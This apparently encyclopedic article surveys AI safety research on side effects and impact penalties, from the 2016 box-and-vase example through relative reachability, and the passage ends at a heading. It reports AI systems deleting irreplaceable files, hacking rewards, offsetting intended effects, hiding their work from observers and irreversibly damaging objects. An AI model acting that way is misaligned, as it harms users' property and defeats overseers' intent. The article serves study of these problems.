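# Avoiding side effects in AI: from the impact penalties of 2016 to irreversible actions by software agents

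## What a side effect is, and the terms needed to discuss it

In AI safety research, a side effect is a change to the world that an AI system's task does not call for and its stated objective does not account for. The term usually implies harm. The standard example, from *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016), is a robot rewarded only for moving a box across a room. A vase of water stands on the shortest path. Going around the vase would take a little longer, and the reward does not depend on keeping it intact, so the robot knocks it over.

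The designer can fix the vase problem by subtracting points for a broken vase, but the same robot could also short out an electrical socket, gouge the walls, or damage other things in the next room. The designer would have to think of each kind of damage beforehand and assign it a penalty. Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on AI risk, pointed out in *Low impact*, a page in the online AI alignment reference Arbital, that a list of forbidden effects is a blacklist, which offers no protection once the system becomes able to affect something that nobody had listed.

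A person told to "move the box" infers the unstated requirements from common sense, but an optimizer does not. Suppose the objective is a weighted sum of features of the world, such as the position of the box or the number of intact vases. Omitting a feature is the same as giving it a weight of zero, so the smallest gain on a weighted feature will outweigh any loss on the omitted one. This is why Shah, Krasheninnikov and colleagues (2019) wrote in *Preferences Implicit in the State of the World* that designers must specify not only what to do but also "the much larger space of what not to do".

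In *Of myths and moonshine* (2014), the computer scientist Stuart Russell went beyond the claim that a system is indifferent to variables outside its objective. He argued that a system optimizing a function of many variables, when the objective depends on only some of them, will often push the others to extreme values. *Dangerous optimisation includes variance minimisation*, a later post on the AI Alignment Forum, accepts this as likely when the system drives the variables it cares about to unusual values, but doubts it when those variables need only reach ordinary ones. For example, a robot has little reason to disrupt the rest of the room if it must move only one box, but more reason if it must move as many as possible.

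We can expect side effects to do more harm than good because people have already arranged the room more or less as they like it, so a random change is more likely to spoil something than to improve it.

### The vocabulary of reinforcement learning

Before language models became dominant, researchers studied side effects mostly in reinforcement learning, where a program learns by trial and error to collect as much reward as it can. The example of the box and the vase is enough to introduce the terms used in reinforcement learning.

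A *state*, $s$, is a full description of the situation at one moment, which here means where the robot and the box are and whether the vase is whole. An *action*, $a$, is what the robot does in one time step, such as moving one square forward. The *reward function*, $r(s, a)$, gives a number for each step, here 1 for the move that delivers the box and 0 for every other move. A *policy*, $\pi(a \mid s)$, is the robot's rule for choosing actions, given as the probability of each action in each state. The *discount factor*, $\gamma$, is a number between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less. A reward that arrives $k$ steps from now is multiplied by $\gamma^k$.

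The transition function, $p(s' \mid s, a)$, gives the probability that action $a$ in state $s$ leads to state $s'$. The set of states $S$, the set of actions $A$, the reward function $r$, the transition function $p$ and the discount factor $\gamma$ make up a *Markov decision process*, $(S, A, r, p, \gamma)$. "Markov" means that what happens next depends only on the present state and action, not on how the robot got there.

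The *value* of a state is the total discounted reward that the robot can expect from it under the best policy:

$$V(s) = \max_{\pi} \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty} \gamma^t r(s_t, a_t)\right], \quad s_0 = s$$

The *Q-value* is the value of taking one particular action and then acting optimally:

$$Q(s, a) = r(s, a) + \gamma \sum_{s'} p(s' \mid s, a)\, V(s')$$

Some invented numbers show why the robot breaks the vase. Let $\gamma$ be 0.9. On the straight path the robot delivers the box with its sixth move, and on the detour with its eighth. At the start, the Q-value of going straight is $0.9^5$, or about 0.59, and the Q-value of turning aside is $0.9^7$, or about 0.48, so the robot goes straight. The vase is part of the state, and the robot may predict that it will break, but the breakage affects neither Q-value. If the designer subtracts a penalty when the vase breaks, on the third move,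 a penalty of 0.14 is enough to make the detour the better choice. But the designer has to anticipate the breakage to include even this small penalty.

A *no-op*, written $a^{\text{noop}}$, is the action of doing nothing for one step. Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, define it as having the same effect as switching the agent off for that step. It allows a comparison between the room after the robot acts and the room as it would be had the robot stood still. In a gridworld, a simulated world laid out like a small game board, the programmer adds such an action. Victoria Krakovna, the DeepMind researcher who led that work, acknowledged in an interview with the podcast AXRP (2021) that "doing nothing" has no such clear definition in the real world.

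An *irreversible transition* is a step from $s$ to $s'$ after which no policy can bring the agent back to $s$, so $\max_{\pi} P(\text{reach } s \mid s', \pi) = 0$. Breaking the vase is one if the robot cannot mend it. Some side effects are reversible, such as shoving aside a rug that anyone can put back. Breaking eggs to make an omelette is irreversible but is not a side effect, because the task requires it. Krakovna and colleagues contrast this with the vase, which the agent can get past without breaking.

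Researchers distinguish side effects from two related problems. In reward hacking, the system earns reward without doing what the designer intended, as when a cleaning robot that is rewarded for seeing no mess switches off its own camera. In unsafe exploration, the system does damage while it is still learning, as when the robot pokes a wet mop into an electrical outlet to find out what happens. The box robot does neither, because it delivers the box as the designer wanted and has finished learning.

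### Older versions of the problem

The problem of specifying what should stay the same is much older than reinforcement learning with neural networks. In *Some Philosophical Problems from the Standpoint of Artificial Intelligence*, McCarthy and Hayes (1969) wanted a program to prove in formal logic that a plan would work. In one example, a person looks up a number in the phone book, dials it and gets into conversation. The proof failed at first because the premises did not guarantee that the person still had a telephone after looking up the number, or that the other party was still at home. McCarthy and Hayes added premises to guarantee both, which they admitted were ad hoc. They noted that with $n$ actions and $m$ facts that can change, a programmer might need $mn$ such statements. For 100 actions and 1,000 facts, that makes 100,000 statements, nearly all of them to say that a particular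 action does not affect a particular fact.

They named this the frame problem. In *The Frame Problem Today*, McCarthy (1987) described it as the problem of how to avoid stating everything that an action does not change. One possible solution, already sketched in 1969, was to list what each action changes and assume that everything else stays the same.

Amodei and colleagues remarked in a footnote that side effects seem related to the frame problem. Shah and colleagues developed the analogy, explaining that a reward function is likely to specify the task but omit the "frame properties", the things the agent should leave alone. The analogy is limited because the frame problem concerns what a program believes about the world, while side effects concern what it tries to bring about. The 1969 remedy also assumes that anything the programmer fails to mention stays the same, whereas a reward function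 leaves the agent free to change anything the designer fails to mention. A robot could therefore have a complete solution to the frame problem, know exactly which objects each of its movements will disturb, and still break the vase.

A second difficulty in the 1969 paper is perhaps closer to the vase example. The plan to phone someone fails if the page has been torn out, the number has been inked over, or the phone system is out of order, and one can keep inventing such obstacles indefinitely. McCarthy and Hayes wrote of "the impossibility of naming every conceivable thing that may go wrong", and offered only tentative ideas for dealing with it.

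Twenty-five years later, the problem turned up in software that acts on real computers. *The First Law of Robotics* (Weld and Etzioni, 1994) takes its title from Isaac Asimov's rule that a robot may not injure a human being. In one of its opening scenarios, a software robot, or "softbot", is told to bring disk use below 90% and does so by deleting irreplaceable documents that nobody had backed up. Language-model agents have since caused real losses of this kind.

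Weld and Etzioni's remedy was to give the planning program two kinds of standing instruction. The first, "dont-disturb", forbids any action that would make a given condition false if it was true at the start. The second, "restore", lets the agent violate the condition temporarily, provided that it restores it by the end, for instance by recompressing files that it had to uncompress. The user's orders take priority over "restore" but not over "dont-disturb", so an agent under a "dont-disturb" instruction must refuse to free disk space if it can do so only by destroying valuable files.

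Before the planner adds an action to its plan, it checks each effect of the action against each constraint. For example, a command that deletes the file paper.tex threatens the constraint that every file must either continue to exist or have a copy on tape. The planner has four possible responses. It can disregard the threat if the effect was already true at the start, but here the file still exists. It can prevent the harmful effect, but this command always removes the file. It can make the effect harmless by first copying the file to tape. Failing that, it must drop the action and look for another way. The check is quick because it does not require comparing every possible plan with every other.

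This approach would have saved the documents, but it rests on assumptions that Weld and Etzioni themselves listed as weak points. It assumes that the agent has complete and correct information about the starting state, that every action has a predictable result, and that nobody but the agent changes anything. Someone also has to write the constraints, which again means listing everything the agent must not damage, such as vases. Hard constraints also work poorly when the task legitimately uses something up. Weld and Etzioni had already raised this problem with the example of an omelette, asking how many eggs to use. They suggested telling the planner to consume as little as possible, but noted that it might then have to examine every plan that reaches the goal.

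They also foresaw trouble with an agent that applies "restore" to changes made by other people. It may undo work that somebody wanted done, or tidy up while that person is still working. Later researchers found much the same behaviour in agents penalised for side effects.

The early discussion of low-impact AI started from a different worry, a machine far more capable than its makers. In *The mathematics of reduced impact*, a post on the forum LessWrong, Armstrong (2012) asked for a number measuring how much an AI changes the world, which designers could subtract from the AI's score. Researchers now call such a term an impact penalty. In Armstrong's thought experiment, a "master" AI writes the code of a second AI and sends it down a wire. A chance event usually lets the code through but occasionally erases it. The master AI compares its forecasts of the world in the two cases. If the forecasts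 hardly differ, the second AI has low impact.

"Differ" is hard to define. Comparing worlds in full detail is useless, because every world that contains the second AI differs from every world that lacks it. Armstrong therefore proposed grouping together worlds that agree on a vast number of measurements, including the GDP of every country, the volume of sewage under every city and the ticket prices of travelling circuses. He conceded in the post that an AI might take over the cosmos and leave all these figures unchanged. Yudkowsky objected in the comments that the penalty would backfire, because the AI would need enormous power to cancel every butterfly effect of its own existence and keep the world on the path it would have taken without the AI. This objection is serious for any penalty that rewards steering the world back towards a reference path.

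In *Low Impact Artificial Intelligences* (dated 2015), Armstrong and Levinstein (2017) set out the general aim, which was to define low impact in a way that would keep even a powerful AI from changing the world extensively when its goal was simple-minded or dangerous. Most work on controlling AI had instead tried to construct safe goals.

### Two open questions

Much of the appeal of measuring impact depends on whether it can be done without first stating what people value. On the Arbital page, Yudkowsky hoped that "have fewer side effects" might have a simple core that a machine could learn from a manageable amount of training, whereas "avoid bad effects" has no such core because "bad" depends on all of human values. In the discussion attached to *Low impact*, a commenter doubted that a separate measure of impact was worthwhile, since an agent could learn directly to predict which changes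 people would call problematic. The commenter argued that an agent clever enough to grasp what a big change is can also learn that big changes are sometimes important, so it should do at least as well as an agent with a separate measure. The page's author replied that such learned judgments may fail once the system finds options unlike anything in its training, and that a few human checkers would never get to a catastrophe that the system had ranked thousandth on its list of concerns.

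By 2021 Krakovna was mostly sceptical, telling AXRP that a measure probably cannot be both useful and free of human values. Armstrong's example of a robot that knocks a bucket of water into a swimming pool shows why. If the water is ordinary, nobody minds, but if it is special in some way, the loss may matter a good deal, even though the physical event is nearly the same. Krakovna still thought a separate penalty might be worth having, even one that draws on human preferences, because people could inspect that part of the objective on its own.

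The other question is whether such a measure helps with real agents. The box robot's environment has a short list of states, known transition probabilities and a no-op defined by the programmer. A language model working at a command line has none of these, and it can delete files belonging to people who never saw its instructions.

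## The proposals of 2016 and 2017

Along with the example of the vase, Amodei and colleagues suggested five ways to prevent side effects. They looked for shared remedies, rather than leaving each designer to write a better reward for each task, because side effects are similar across tasks. A robot should not knock over furniture, for example, whether it is painting, cleaning or carrying boxes. A shared remedy might therefore work for tasks that its inventors never considered. The suggestions are sketches, none longer than four paragraphs, and Amodei and colleagues pointed out flaws in most of them.

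### Penalizing change

The most direct suggestion is an impact penalty. The agent may still change things, but it either prefers ways of doing its task that change little else or has a limit on how much it may change. The difficulty is defining "change".

Suppose the designer measures the distance $d$ between the present state $s_i$ and the initial state $s_0$, and subtracts it from the reward with some weight $\lambda$:

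$$r(s_i, a_i) - \lambda\, d(s_i, s_0)$$

A robot that breaks the vase now loses points at every later step, because the room never returns to $s_0$. But it loses the same points if the cat breaks the vase, and it loses some when a person takes a book from the shelf. Amodei and colleagues called this version "very naive" because the agent would resist all change, including natural change and other agents' actions. The robot could raise its score by taking the book from the person and putting it back, which is an example of interference.

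A somewhat better version compares the future in which the agent follows its policy with one in which it follows a passive policy, $\pi_{\text{null}}$, such as standing still with its motors off. The person takes the book in both futures, so the book no longer counts. But stopping is not always passive. If a robot carrying a heavy box suddenly stops, the box falls. Compared with that future, setting the box down gently counts as a change and dropping it does not. Amodei and colleagues suggested replacing the passive policy with one that is known to be safe but does the task poorly, and looking for improvements from there. This works only if a safe policy is already available. Krakovna and colleagues later examined the choice of baseline much more thoroughly.

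Both versions also depend on how the designer describes the state. A spinning fan is always changing if the description includes the angle of each blade, but not if it includes only whether the fan is on. Under the more detailed description, a robot penalized for distance from the initial state could reduce its penalty by jamming the blades in their starting position.

A designer who cannot write down a good penalty might have the agent learn one. Amodei and colleagues proposed training an agent on many tasks, with separate parameters for the task and for side effects. On a new task, the agent would keep what it had learned about side effects and relearn the rest. They expected this to speed up learning, and thought that a penalty already certified on one task might be easier to certify on the next. Their only caveat was that it must make sense to keep one part without the other. They did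 not specify where the training signal would come from. Someone would have to label side effects, such as broken vases, in the training tasks, and a robot trained only around furniture may learn nothing about electrical sockets.

### Penalizing influence

An agent can be dangerous before it changes anything. Amodei and colleagues preferred that a cleaning robot not carry a bucket of water into a room full of sensitive electronics, even if it did not plan to use the water there. To penalize such situations, they considered using empowerment, a measure of how much an agent could affect its surroundings.

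Empowerment treats the agent's actions as messages sent down a channel, and the later state of the world as what comes out at the other end. In information theory, the mutual information between an action $A$ and a state $S$ is $I(S;A) = H(S) - H(S \mid A)$, the uncertainty about the state minus the uncertainty that remains once one knows the action. The capacity of the channel is the highest mutual information that any way of choosing the actions can produce. Salge, Glackin and Polani (2013), in *Empowerment*, gave the definition for a single step as

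$$\mathfrak{E} = \max_{p(a)} I(S_{t+1}; A_t)$$

and extended it to sequences of $n$ actions. In a world without chance, the actions settle the outcome, so $H(S \mid A)$ is zero and empowerment becomes the base-2 logarithm of the number of distinguishable states that the agent can reach. An agent that can reach eight states has three bits of empowerment.

Researchers had usually wanted agents to maximize empowerment. Salge and colleagues treated it as a stand-in for being prepared, and began by asking whether it is better to own a corkscrew or not. In *Variational Information Maximisation for Intrinsically Motivated Reinforcement Learning*, Mohamed and Rezende (2015) trained neural networks to estimate empowerment from images, because it soon becomes impossible to calculate exactly as the number of movable objects grows. In one of their simulations, empowerment was highest around a key until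 the agent picked it up, and then near the door that the key opened. In another, an agent rewarded only for empowerment built a brick wall to hold back lava.

Amodei and colleagues considered reversing the sign, so that the agent would lose reward for having many options. They explained that this would not quite work, because empowerment depends on how many outcomes an agent can choose between, not on how much those outcomes matter. A button that cuts the power to a million houses has two outcomes, so it gives the agent $\log_2 2 = 1$ bit of empowerment, the same as the switch on a desk lamp.

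A person who writes down everything the agent does creates the opposite error, since every sequence of actions then leaves a different record. An agent on a large open grid that can move in four directions or stay put can reach 61 squares in five steps, which gives 5.9 bits. If somebody writes down each move, all $5^5 = 3{,}125$ sequences lead to different states, and the figure rises to 11.6 bits. That is the maximum for five such moves, although the only extra effect on the world is the written record.

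The penalty can even cause the damage it is meant to prevent. Suppose the robot can reach any of four squares within its planning horizon, with the vase either whole or broken. That makes eight possible end states, or three bits. Once the vase is broken, only four remain, or two bits. Breaking the vase now removes the option of breaking it later, so the robot incurs a smaller penalty from then on.

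Earlier work on empowerment points to two further problems. Mohamed and Rezende found that an agent has high empowerment next to a box it can push, because pushing the box lets it reach more states. A robot penalized for empowerment would therefore have a reason to stay away from the box it is supposed to move. Salge and colleagues counted only effects that reach the agent's own sensors, whereas Amodei and colleagues wrote about the state of the environment. If a designer based the penalty on the sensor version, the robot would incur no penalty for pressing the button as long as it could not perceive the houses going dark.

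Amodei and colleagues still found the example encouraging, since it showed that a simple formula can capture something general about influence without a list of valuable objects. The concept remains in use, for humans as well as machines. *Goal Revelation as a Bridge Between Information-Theoretic Empowerment and Capability-Based Human Power* (2026) uses a version of it as one measure of the power of a human acting alongside a robot.

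### Other people's interests and uncertain rewards

An agent need not avoid a side effect that everyone likes, so Amodei and colleagues regarded low impact as a proxy for their real aim, which was to keep the agent from harming the interests of others. The obvious way to achieve this is to have the agent model the people around it. In cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, which Dylan Hadfield-Menell and colleagues introduced in 2016, a human and a robot work together towards the human's goals, which the robot has to infer. Such a robot would go around the vase because it had inferred that somebody wants it intact. Amodei and colleagues judged that practical systems were still far from having models of people rich enough for this to work in general.

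"Concrete Problems in AI Safety" also suggested a "reward autoencoder". An autoencoder is a pair of neural networks, one of which turns an input into a code while the other reconstructs the input from the code. Here the input would be the agent's reward function, the code would be its behaviour, and the decoder would be an observer inferring the reward function from that behaviour. Training would favour behaviour that makes the agent's goal easy to infer. Actions with many side effects might be harder to decode, in which case the agent would learn to avoid them without an explicit penalty. It is not clear that this would work, because a robot that pushes a box straight across a room, knocking over a vase on the way, can still make its goal fairly obvious.

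The last suggestion was to make the agent uncertain about its reward by giving it a probability distribution over many reward functions, weighted to reflect that a random change is more likely to be bad than good. Suppose the agent thinks that disturbing an unfamiliar object has an 80% chance of losing it one point and a 20% chance of gaining it one. It expects to lose 0.6 points, so it leaves the object alone unless it would gain more than that on the task. With even odds the expected loss would be zero, and the agent would be no more careful than before. The protection comes from the lopsided prior rather than from uncertainty itself, and such a prior again needs a baseline to define "changes", as Amodei and colleagues acknowledged. Shah and colleagues later tried to get some of this information from the state in which people had left the room.

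Amodei and colleagues proposed first testing a method in a toy environment with a simple goal, such as moving a block, and many obstacles, such as vases, that nobody had told the agent to avoid. The goal would stay the same while the obstacles changed at random in every episode, so that the agent could not succeed by memorizing a safe route. They thought some of Mohamed and Rezende's worlds of lava, rooms and keys might be suitable. If the method worked there, researchers would move on to real environments, where side effects are more varied. Amodei and colleagues ultimately wanted the same penalty to work in "totally new applications". This last requirement is the hardest, because a designer thinking of vases can easily choose a distance measure that happens to suit vases. They added that even a good method would not replace extensive testing or careful thought about how each system might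 fail.

### Comparison with a world without the AI

Armstrong and Levinstein had a more powerful system in mind, one that might respond to the order "filter spam" by shutting down the internet. Their paper gives the AI the utility function

$$U = u - \mu R$$

where $u$ is the task, $R$ is the penalty for impact and $\mu$ sets the penalty's weight. They required $u$ to have an upper bound that is fairly easy to approach. In *The mathematics of reduced impact*, for example, Armstrong had imagined an AI that gains nothing from paperclips beyond the first thousand. $R$ has no such bound, so the AI should not find it worthwhile to accept an enormous impact for a little more of $u$.

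Their baseline is the world in which nobody succeeds in switching the AI on. As in Armstrong's 2012 thought experiment, the start signal passes through an unstable gas that very occasionally, by chance, blocks it. $X$ means that the signal gets through, and $\neg X$ means that it does not. The AI has low impact if its forecasts for the two cases are similar. The designers would also keep the AI in a sealed box, mainly to stop people from finding out whether it is running and reacting to that alone.

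This baseline avoids the problem of the heavy box, because an AI that never started would not have picked it up. But the baseline is awkward in its own way, because people would probably try again if the signal failed, as Armstrong and Levinstein mention in a footnote.

No two such worlds will match in detail. Armstrong and Levinstein give the example of an AI that makes breakfast for a capricious voter on the day of a very close election. The voter has apricots instead of biscuits, votes for Alice instead of Bob, and Alice wins. Armstrong and Levinstein did not want to call this high impact, since many small things could have changed the result. They proposed comparing probabilities estimated in advance. The AI cannot foresee how apricots will affect the election, so Alice's chances are the same in both forecasts.

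They kept Armstrong's idea of grouping together worlds that agree on a long list of measurements. The list would hold millions or billions of unrelated variables, such as the air pressure in Dhaka, the brightness of the night at the South Pole, the rotation speed of Jupiter's moon Io and the closing figures of the Shanghai stock exchange. With $V_w$ for the list of values in world $w$, one possible penalty is the largest difference in probability for any combination of values:

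$$R = \max_w \left| P(V_w \mid X) - P(V_w \mid \neg X) \right|$$

The AI only needs to estimate what values the variables would take, so nobody has to measure them. The designers must leave out anything too closely tied to the AI, such as its own electricity use, but can include the electricity use of the whole county. The hope is that an AI cannot gain great power without disturbing at least one of the variables. An AI in control of the world could hold them all steady, as Armstrong had conceded in 2012, so the penalty has to deter it before it gains that control.

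The formula becomes less reliable as the list grows. Suppose the list has 1,000 independent yes-or-no variables, each with an even chance of "yes" if the AI is off, and the AI raises each chance to 90%. The most likely combination, "yes" to everything, then has a probability of $0.9^{1000}$, or about $10^{-46}$. $R$ is therefore practically zero, even though the AI has changed the probability of every variable.

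Armstrong and Levinstein allowed for "softer" versions of the formula. Armstrong's 2012 post had added up the differences over all combinations, which would register this shift, but a sum can be too sensitive. With a billion variables, moving each chance from 50% to 51% brings the sum almost to its maximum, so a catastrophe could hardly score worse. Yudkowsky warned on Arbital that once every available action incurs the maximum penalty, the penalty no longer affects which action the AI chooses. He added that this problem might not show in training, while the AI's model of the world was still so crude that most actions seemed to leave most things unchanged.

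Armstrong and Levinstein sketched other measures of impact. One takes a large set of utility functions, meant to cover roughly everything people might care about, and asks whether knowing $X$ changes the expected value of any of them. (Attainable utility preservation later also used a set of other goals, but measured how well the agent could pursue them.) Another measure is based on detectability. If nobody today can tell from all the evidence whether a certain person lived in nineteenth-century London, that person probably had little impact. The formula gives the fraction of all data about the future that an ideal reasoner would need to conclude that the AI was ten times more likely to have been on than off, or the reverse. A high fraction means low impact, so the formula would have to be reversed to serve as a penalty.

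Armstrong and Levinstein also considered comparing only the general shape of the two forecasts, one with the AI and one without it. They reasoned that a powerful AI would make the future less uncertain, which would change the forecast's shape. They admitted that an AI might thoroughly reorganize the world and still leave the forecast with the same shape.

### Getting useful work from a low-impact AI

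An AI that changes nothing is safe but useless. The designers could start with a $\mu$ so large that the AI does nothing, then lower it until the AI starts to act. Armstrong and Levinstein thought this unsafe, since a million small reductions might have no effect and the next might skip the useful range and make the AI dangerous. There may be no setting that is both safe and useful. The mere news that the AI had done something could affect later AI development, economic policy or philosophy, and an AI that foresees this must either do nothing or accept a large impact.

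They therefore looked for ways to exempt the effects people want. The simplest way is to leave the AI's message to its operators out of the calculation of $R$. This blocks other routes of influence but does not make the message itself safe.

A more careful version uses an announcement. Suppose the AI recommends one stock out of a thousand, and a random pick replaces its recommendation if the AI is off. If the chosen stock does better than all the others, the operators announce that the advice was good. The AI then has to keep the world in which it gave good advice similar to the world in which a random pick succeeded. A random pick would succeed one time in a thousand.

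"Low Impact Artificial Intelligences" (2017) describes a scheme for using a laser to deflect an asteroid heading for Earth. A single low-impact AI would not aim the laser, because saving the Earth is a large impact. The scheme therefore uses two AIs, Alice and Bob. Alice calculates the horizontal coordinate, and its objective counts only worlds in which Bob is off. Bob does the same for the vertical coordinate, counting only worlds in which Alice is off. In those worlds the laser misses, so giving the correct coordinate has low impact. Because both AIs are actually on, the laser receives both coordinates and hits the asteroid.

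Armstrong and Levinstein noted that the scheme fails if the AIs are robots that can see each other, because each must then act as if the other were off while seeing that the other is on. In a comment on Armstrong's post *Paper on reduced impact ideas* (2017), Vanessa Kosoy objected that a safe program for answering mathematical questions could do the job if there were a full mathematical model of the laser and the asteroid. Without that model, Kosoy argued, an AI would have to work out the physics itself and might find a "correct" coordinate that influences the world in some way nobody intended.

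The paper ends with a list of unsolved problems. The AI might find a loophole that its designers missed. It also calculates $R$ with its own methods of estimating probability, and modifying them might change what the penalty measures. Several low-impact AIs might together have a large impact. Arbital credits Armstrong with noticing an especially difficult case of this, in which two AIs stand ready to take over each other's task. Each predicts that if it did nothing, the other would do the same work, so it calculates that its own impact is close to zero.

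Armstrong and Levinstein proposed to deal with multiple AIs by making each indifferent to the others, but called this a patch. They would have preferred a proof that no further problems remain, because patching stops "when we can no longer think of reasons it is unsafe".

### Separating intended effects from side effects

Taylor, Yudkowsky and colleagues (2016) identified a more basic difficulty in *Alignment for Advanced Machine Learning Systems*, a research agenda from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that works on the risks of very capable AI. They wanted methods that would still work on systems far more capable than those of the day, and considered a method unsatisfactory if it depended on the system never discovering some fact. The asteroid scheme looks doubtful by that standard.

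Taylor and colleagues give the example of an AI that builds a house for a homeless family. It should greatly improve the family's circumstances without tearing down the neighbours' houses for materials, but an impact penalty counts both effects. They illustrated Armstrong and Levinstein's approach with the earth mover's distance, which measures how much probability must shift from some outcomes to others, and how far. This measure works better with long lists of variables, since moving every variable's probability from 50% to 51% gives a much smaller distance than moving it to 90%. But the designer must specify how far apart any two outcomes are, which brings back the problem of the spinning fan.

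A better distance measure does not solve the problem with the house. Whoever moves in will live differently for years, which may affect their career and the local economy, and all of these changes add to the penalty. The AI might get a better score by building the house and then keeping the occupants out. This is called offsetting. Yudkowsky gave another example on Arbital, in which an AI cures cancer and then kills enough people to keep the death rate where it was. Taylor and colleagues also imagined an AI under an impact penalty using all its resources to keep bystanders from noticing it at work.

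They suggested using cause and effect to separate intended effects from side effects. Effects that follow from the house's existence, such as the family living in it, are probably intended, while others, such as the loss of the neighbours' walls, probably are not. The AI would then choose a plan that has the intended effects and as few of the others as possible. They conceded that this test is imperfect. A badly designed house may collapse, which follows from building it but is unwanted, and buying materials costs money, which does not follow from the finished house but is acceptable. For such cases they proposed that the AI ask its operator.

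On Arbital, Yudkowsky considered much the same exemption and found it too generous. If an AI paints all cars pink with self-replicating nanomachines, the exemption would also cover the nanomachines' further spread, since that too is a consequence of the cars being pink. Accepting that people will notice the new colour while ruling out the spread of the machines requires a value judgment, which a general measure of impact was meant to avoid. He thought such a measure could still be useful if it reliably found all the large effects of a plan and listed them by size, so that the operators could decide which to allow.

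## Relative reachability: penalizing the loss of reachable states (2018–2019)

Armstrong and Levinstein, like Amodei and colleagues, reasoned about how an agent with an impact penalty would behave but did not build one. Such reasoning is easy to get wrong. Daniel Filan, the host of AXRP, told Krakovna that he had misjudged how her penalty would treat a simple example because he had overlooked part of the definition. Krakovna preferred to test each penalty in a toy world small enough that its designers would know what good behaviour looked like, and DeepMind already had a suitable one.

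### The box in the corner

*AI Safety Gridworlds* (Leike, Martic and colleagues, 2017) presented nine small test worlds covering eight safety problems, including side effects. Each world has two scoring functions. The agent observes and learns from the reward function, $R$, but never observes the performance function, $R^*$, which reflects what the designers want and covers both the task and safety. An agent that does well on $R$ and badly on $R^*$ has earned its reward in a way the designers did not intend.

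The side effects environment, which later papers call the Box environment, is a variation on the puzzle game Sokoban. The agent earns 50 points for reaching a goal square and loses one point for every step. A box stands in the way, and the agent can push it but not pull it. The shortest route pushes the box down into a corner, and the agent can't get it out again. A slightly longer route pushes it to the right, where the agent can still push it back. $R^*$ subtracts 10 points for a box in a corner and 5 for a box against a continuous wall, but the agent cannot see these penalties. Gallego (2026), in *Discovering Agentic Safety Specifications from 1-Bit Danger Signals*, reports 45 points of reward and 35 of performance for the short route, and 43 of each for the longer one. The agent therefore earns two more points of reward by pushing the box into the corner.

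Leike and colleagues trained two deep reinforcement learning agents, A2C and Rainbow, for a million steps each. Both learned to collect a high reward but ignored whether the box could be moved back. This was expected, since neither algorithm has a mechanism for avoiding side effects. Leike and colleagues wanted a method that would also work in other environments, and warned that training an agent using $R^*$ would not count as progress.

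Language models have the same trouble with the box when nobody warns them. In *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents*, Çağatan and Zhao (2026) gave four models a text version of the grid without stating the goal or the rewards. All four models' hidden scores were 6 to 10 points lower than their visible ones. Gallego explained the layout and the rules of movement but gave no hint that corners mattered. With a fixed prompt, Gemini 3 Flash pushed the box into the corner every time, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 did so in most attempts. Gallego then let the models revise their own instructions after each round, using a monitor that flagged dangerous steps without explaining them. Both models usually found the longer route within a round or two. They could already plan the detour but had no reason to take it, because nothing in the grid suggests that anyone will need the box again.

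An impact penalty is meant to supply that reason without a monitor that already knows about boxes and corners.

### Two choices in every penalty

Krakovna and colleagues published the first version of their paper in 2018 and a substantial revision in 2019. The revision treats an impact penalty as a combination of two separate choices. The designer picks a baseline, $s'_t$, which is the state to compare the present state with, and a deviation measure, $d$, which gives the size of the difference. At each step the agent then receives

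$$r(s_t, a_t) - \beta \cdot d(s_{t+1}; s'_{t+1})$$

where $r$ is the task reward and $\beta$ sets the weight of the penalty.

The weight $\beta$ must be large enough to stop the agent from breaking a vase for a shortcut, but small enough to let it break eggs for an omelette. Suppose that breaking either the vase or the eggs gives a deviation of 0.5, penalized once, that the shortcut that breaks the vase saves 2 points, and that an omelette is worth 50. The agent spares the vase if $0.5\beta$ is more than 2 and still makes the omelette if $0.5\beta$ is less than 50, so any $\beta$ between 4 and 100 gives the right behaviour in both cases. A strict rule against making the starting state unreachable would forbid the omelette.

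This only works because the omelette is worth much more than the shortcut. The formula does not identify which effects the task requires. If the shortcut were worth 60 points, an agent with a $\beta$ low enough to let it make the omelette would also break the vase to take the shortcut.

### Three baselines

The simplest baseline is the starting state, $s_0$, which Amodei and colleagues had already called naive. To test it in a world that changes by itself, Krakovna and colleagues built the Sushi environment, a restaurant with a conveyor belt. A dish of sushi moves one square to the right after each of the agent's actions, and a hungry person eats the sushi when the dish reaches the end. The agent earns 50 points for reaching a goal square elsewhere. The agent can get there in the same number of steps whether it leaves the sushi alone or knocks it off the belt on the way.

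If the penalty uses the starting state as its baseline, the agent has a reason to take the sushi away before the person can eat it. Krakovna and colleagues call this interference. They had only examples of it in 2018, and Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues set out to formalize the idea in *Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks* (2020). Krakovna told AXRP that their test removes the task reward and checks whether the agent would still do best by following the baseline policy, for instance by standing still. If it would do better by taking someone's sushi, the penalty encourages interference.

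The inaction baseline, $s_t^{(0)}$, is the state the world would be in at time $t$ if the agent had done nothing since the start. Like the passive policy of 2016, it removes the incentive to interfere, because the person also eats the sushi when the agent does nothing.

But the inaction baseline causes trouble when the agent's task is to prevent something. In the Vase environment, a belt carries a vase that will break when it reaches the end, and the agent earns 50 points for taking it off. Because the vase breaks in the inaction baseline, rescuing it counts as a deviation, and the agent is penalized at every remaining step of the episode. The agent can avoid further penalties by putting the vase back on the belt after collecting the reward, which is called offsetting.

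Krakovna later became less fond of this test. She told AXRP that in its first version, the agent repeatedly put the vase back on the belt and took it off again to collect the reward each time. She stopped this by arranging the belt so that a vase put back on it stayed out of the agent's reach. The task reward was arguably part of the problem, because rewarding the agent for every step in which the vase is whole, rather than for rescuing it, would have removed the incentive to put it back.

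The 2019 revision adopted a third baseline from the work on attainable utility preservation (AUP). The stepwise inaction baseline, $s_t^{(t-1)}$, is the state the world would be in if the agent had done nothing instead of its last action. When the agent lifts the vase off the belt, it pays once for the difference between lifting and not lifting. At the next step, a safe vase is already part of the baseline, so the agent gains nothing by putting it back. (Krakovna came to doubt this baseline by 2020, because an agent should sometimes undo its own effects.)

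Comparing single steps misses delayed damage. If the agent puts an intact vase on the belt, the vase is still whole one step later, so the comparison shows little difference. By the time the vase breaks, doing nothing at that step would not have saved it, so the baseline also includes a broken vase. Krakovna and colleagues addressed this with inaction rollouts. The designer simulates the agent doing nothing from both the present state and the baseline state, then compares the two futures. The vase breaks only in the first, so the penalty applies as soon as the agent puts it on the belt.

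### Measuring what the agent can still reach

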